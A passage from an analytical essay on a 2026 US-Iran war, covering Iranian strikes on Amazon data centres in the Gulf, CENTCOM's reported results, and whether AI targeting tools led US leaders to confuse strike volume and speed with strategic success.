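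Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in April, and in July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the company's main data hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). In September, AWS told customers that it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones (InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026)). This makes the July claim of heavy damage more believable, though it doesn't establish which attack caused the loss. Customers who had followed the company's advice in March to move their data elsewhere would have kept it.

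Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had targeted the site in the first Bahrain attack "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. That is a strange purpose for a drone strike, and Amazon said that the drone only landed near the site. But direct hits on two separate data centres in the Emirates are unlikely to have been accidents.

The US military does use AWS. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that the military runs the unclassified version of Claude on it. No published evidence shows that the military ran Claude in the damaged buildings, and a user in the Gulf can use Claude from a data centre on another continent. The Pentagon has not disclosed any effect on its operations. CENTCOM's totals suggest that any effect was small, because US forces hit about 250 targets on the day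 of the attack and averaged about 500 a day later that week.

In his May statement to Congress, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, cited these attacks as evidence of a larger plan. He wrote that America's adversaries could win only by "controlling the means of AI production". He was arguing for new military computing centres, including small, easily replaced "data centers in a box". Iran damaged commercial buildings that served banks and shops, which falls far short of controlling AI production. But the Guards did threaten Western technology companies and AI data centres in the Gulf, so Stanley was probably right that Iran saw them as a weak point.

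The strikes' main effect may be on investment. The Gulf states had attracted huge commitments from technology companies, including plans for a campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in September that the Emirates were revising their plans for AI data centres because of the attacks. Data centres are hard to protect from air attack because an attacker can shut one down by hitting only the cooling equipment outside.

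Kahn writes that the March attack is "believed to be the first" time anyone had deliberately targeted data centres for air strikes in a conflict. That is probably too broad, because Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had aimed an early cruise missile attack on Ukraine at a government data centre. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. Tom's Hardware quotes it as calling the March attack the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, meaning one of the few companies that run data centres on an enormous scale. But that is a first for cloud computing, and would have been one even if nobody had used the buildings for AI.

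### What the campaign achieved

On 14 May Cooper told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his forces had "achieved our military objectives" in less than 40 days. According to the US Department of War's account of the hearing, the objectives were to weaken Iran's missile forces and navy and to wreck the industry that could rebuild them. In his written statement, Cooper said the campaign had damaged or destroyed more than 85% of the industry that made Iran's missiles, drones and naval equipment. He also said US forces had knocked out 82% of Iran's air defence missile systems, sunk or destroyed 161 vessels, and eliminated more than 90% of about 8,000 naval mines.

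Senators questioned how much these figures meant. CBS News' *CENTCOM chief tells senators Iran's hold on Strait of Hormuz has weakened* (2026) cites an April CBS report that Iran had kept at least half of its ballistic missiles and launchers. Cooper rejected a higher estimate of about 70% of the missiles but said the real number was classified. Stewart and Chiacu reported for Reuters that US intelligence also suggested Iran retained a significant force of missiles, drones and small boats. Both sides could be largely right, because bombing a missile factory doesn't destroy missiles that have already left it.

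Even Cooper's figures help explain why the Strait of Hormuz stayed dangerous, since eliminating 90% of 8,000 mines would still leave 800. Cooper told the senators that Iran's ability to stop trade had fallen dramatically, but that its "voice is very loud" and shipping companies and insurers could hear the threats. Iran could stop trade without sinking most of the ships in the strait if it made the journey too risky to insure.

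Suppose Iran had 1,000 drones able to reach the strait and the US destroyed 900 of them. If one drone a week is enough to keep most tankers away, the remaining 100 would last almost two years. The US would have destroyed 90% of the drones without reopening the strait. Better targeting software might raise that to 95%, but the remaining 50 drones would still last nearly a year.

Air power had other limits. A May commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations argued that American bombing would be no more decisive than it had been in March, and might provoke more attacks on energy sites in the Gulf. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power had failed yet again, even with help from AI. "Failed" is too strong if it refers to Cooper's military aims, but much fairer if the aim was to make Iran accept American terms or give up its hold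 on the strait.

### The "exhausted" target list

In July, US forces bombed Iranian targets around the strait for two weeks. According to O'Connor in Newsweek, Cooper then told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted".

The original report, Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), makes a narrower claim. It relies on two anonymous sources and says Cooper was referring to the targets of the two-week campaign. He also said that the US had never struck 20% of the targets it had designated for Operation Epic Fury. If the 13,000 targets it did strike were the other 80%, about 3,250 remained. If that 80% didn't include the 4,000 dynamic targets, which staffs found during the war, about 2,250 remained.

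Cooper thought the July strikes had significantly weakened Iran's ability to attack ships, but advised that there was no point in continuing them unless the president was ready to return to a full-scale war. Trump paused the strikes on 24 July. More AI software could have found more targets along the coast, but it couldn't have settled whether hitting them was worth a wider war.

AI couldn't replace weapons or rested crews either. General Caine warned privately that a shortage of air defence interceptors could make it harder to protect American forces and their allies, Axios reports. By late August, other senior commanders were warning that the campaign was straining troops, ships and weapons stocks, according to Ynet's *'Too much, for too long'* (2026). Finding targets faster can even worsen shortages if it leads a military to use up its bombs sooner.

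### Did leaders mistake speed for victory?

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his view, militaries use targeting systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and the systems don't assess whether striking more targets faster will bring strategic success. Leaders were surprised when the war did not go as they expected. O'Connor reported that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the strait.

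The former officials O'Connor interviewed thought the software had largely done what its makers programmed it to do, although the headline of his article says that AI "betrayed" Trump's war. Feldstein criticises the people who treated the software's output as a measure of success. Official statements partly support him. Stanley told Congress that the campaign was proving the power of AI-enabled warfare, and his main evidence was the number of targets and the time saved.

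Cooper fits the description less well. He also counted strikes, but he reported what they had destroyed, and in July he recommended stopping when he thought more bombing would achieve little. He had promoted AI tools in March, but when he explained the campaign's success to the Senate, he credited "months of careful planning built upon decades of experience", though a commander would naturally praise his planners.

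A new method of warfare does not necessarily decide a war. In 1944 Germany became the first country to attack cities with long-range ballistic missiles. The V-2 permanently changed warfare, but Germany lost within a year because the missiles could not stop the armies advancing on it. In the Iran war, AI may have helped American staffs prepare more targets in a day than they could have without it. But whether Iran would negotiate and whether tankers would return to the strait depended on decisions by Iran's leaders and insurance companies.

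AI could still have affected the course of the war in ways that are hard to see, such as by helping US forces find more missile launchers. It could also have done harm. The Washington Institute warns that accepting AI recommendations without question can have strategic consequences, and the Minab strike shows how serious a targeting error can be, whatever part software played in it. Iran used the strike in its propaganda, and a group of hackers named themselves after it.

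If Feldstein is right, AI's largest effect may have come before the war began. A president who hears that his forces can hit 1,000 targets in a day may expect a short war and be readier to start one. No public record shows that Trump reasoned this way. The planning documents might show that he did, if they estimate how many days of bombing Iran would endure before giving in.
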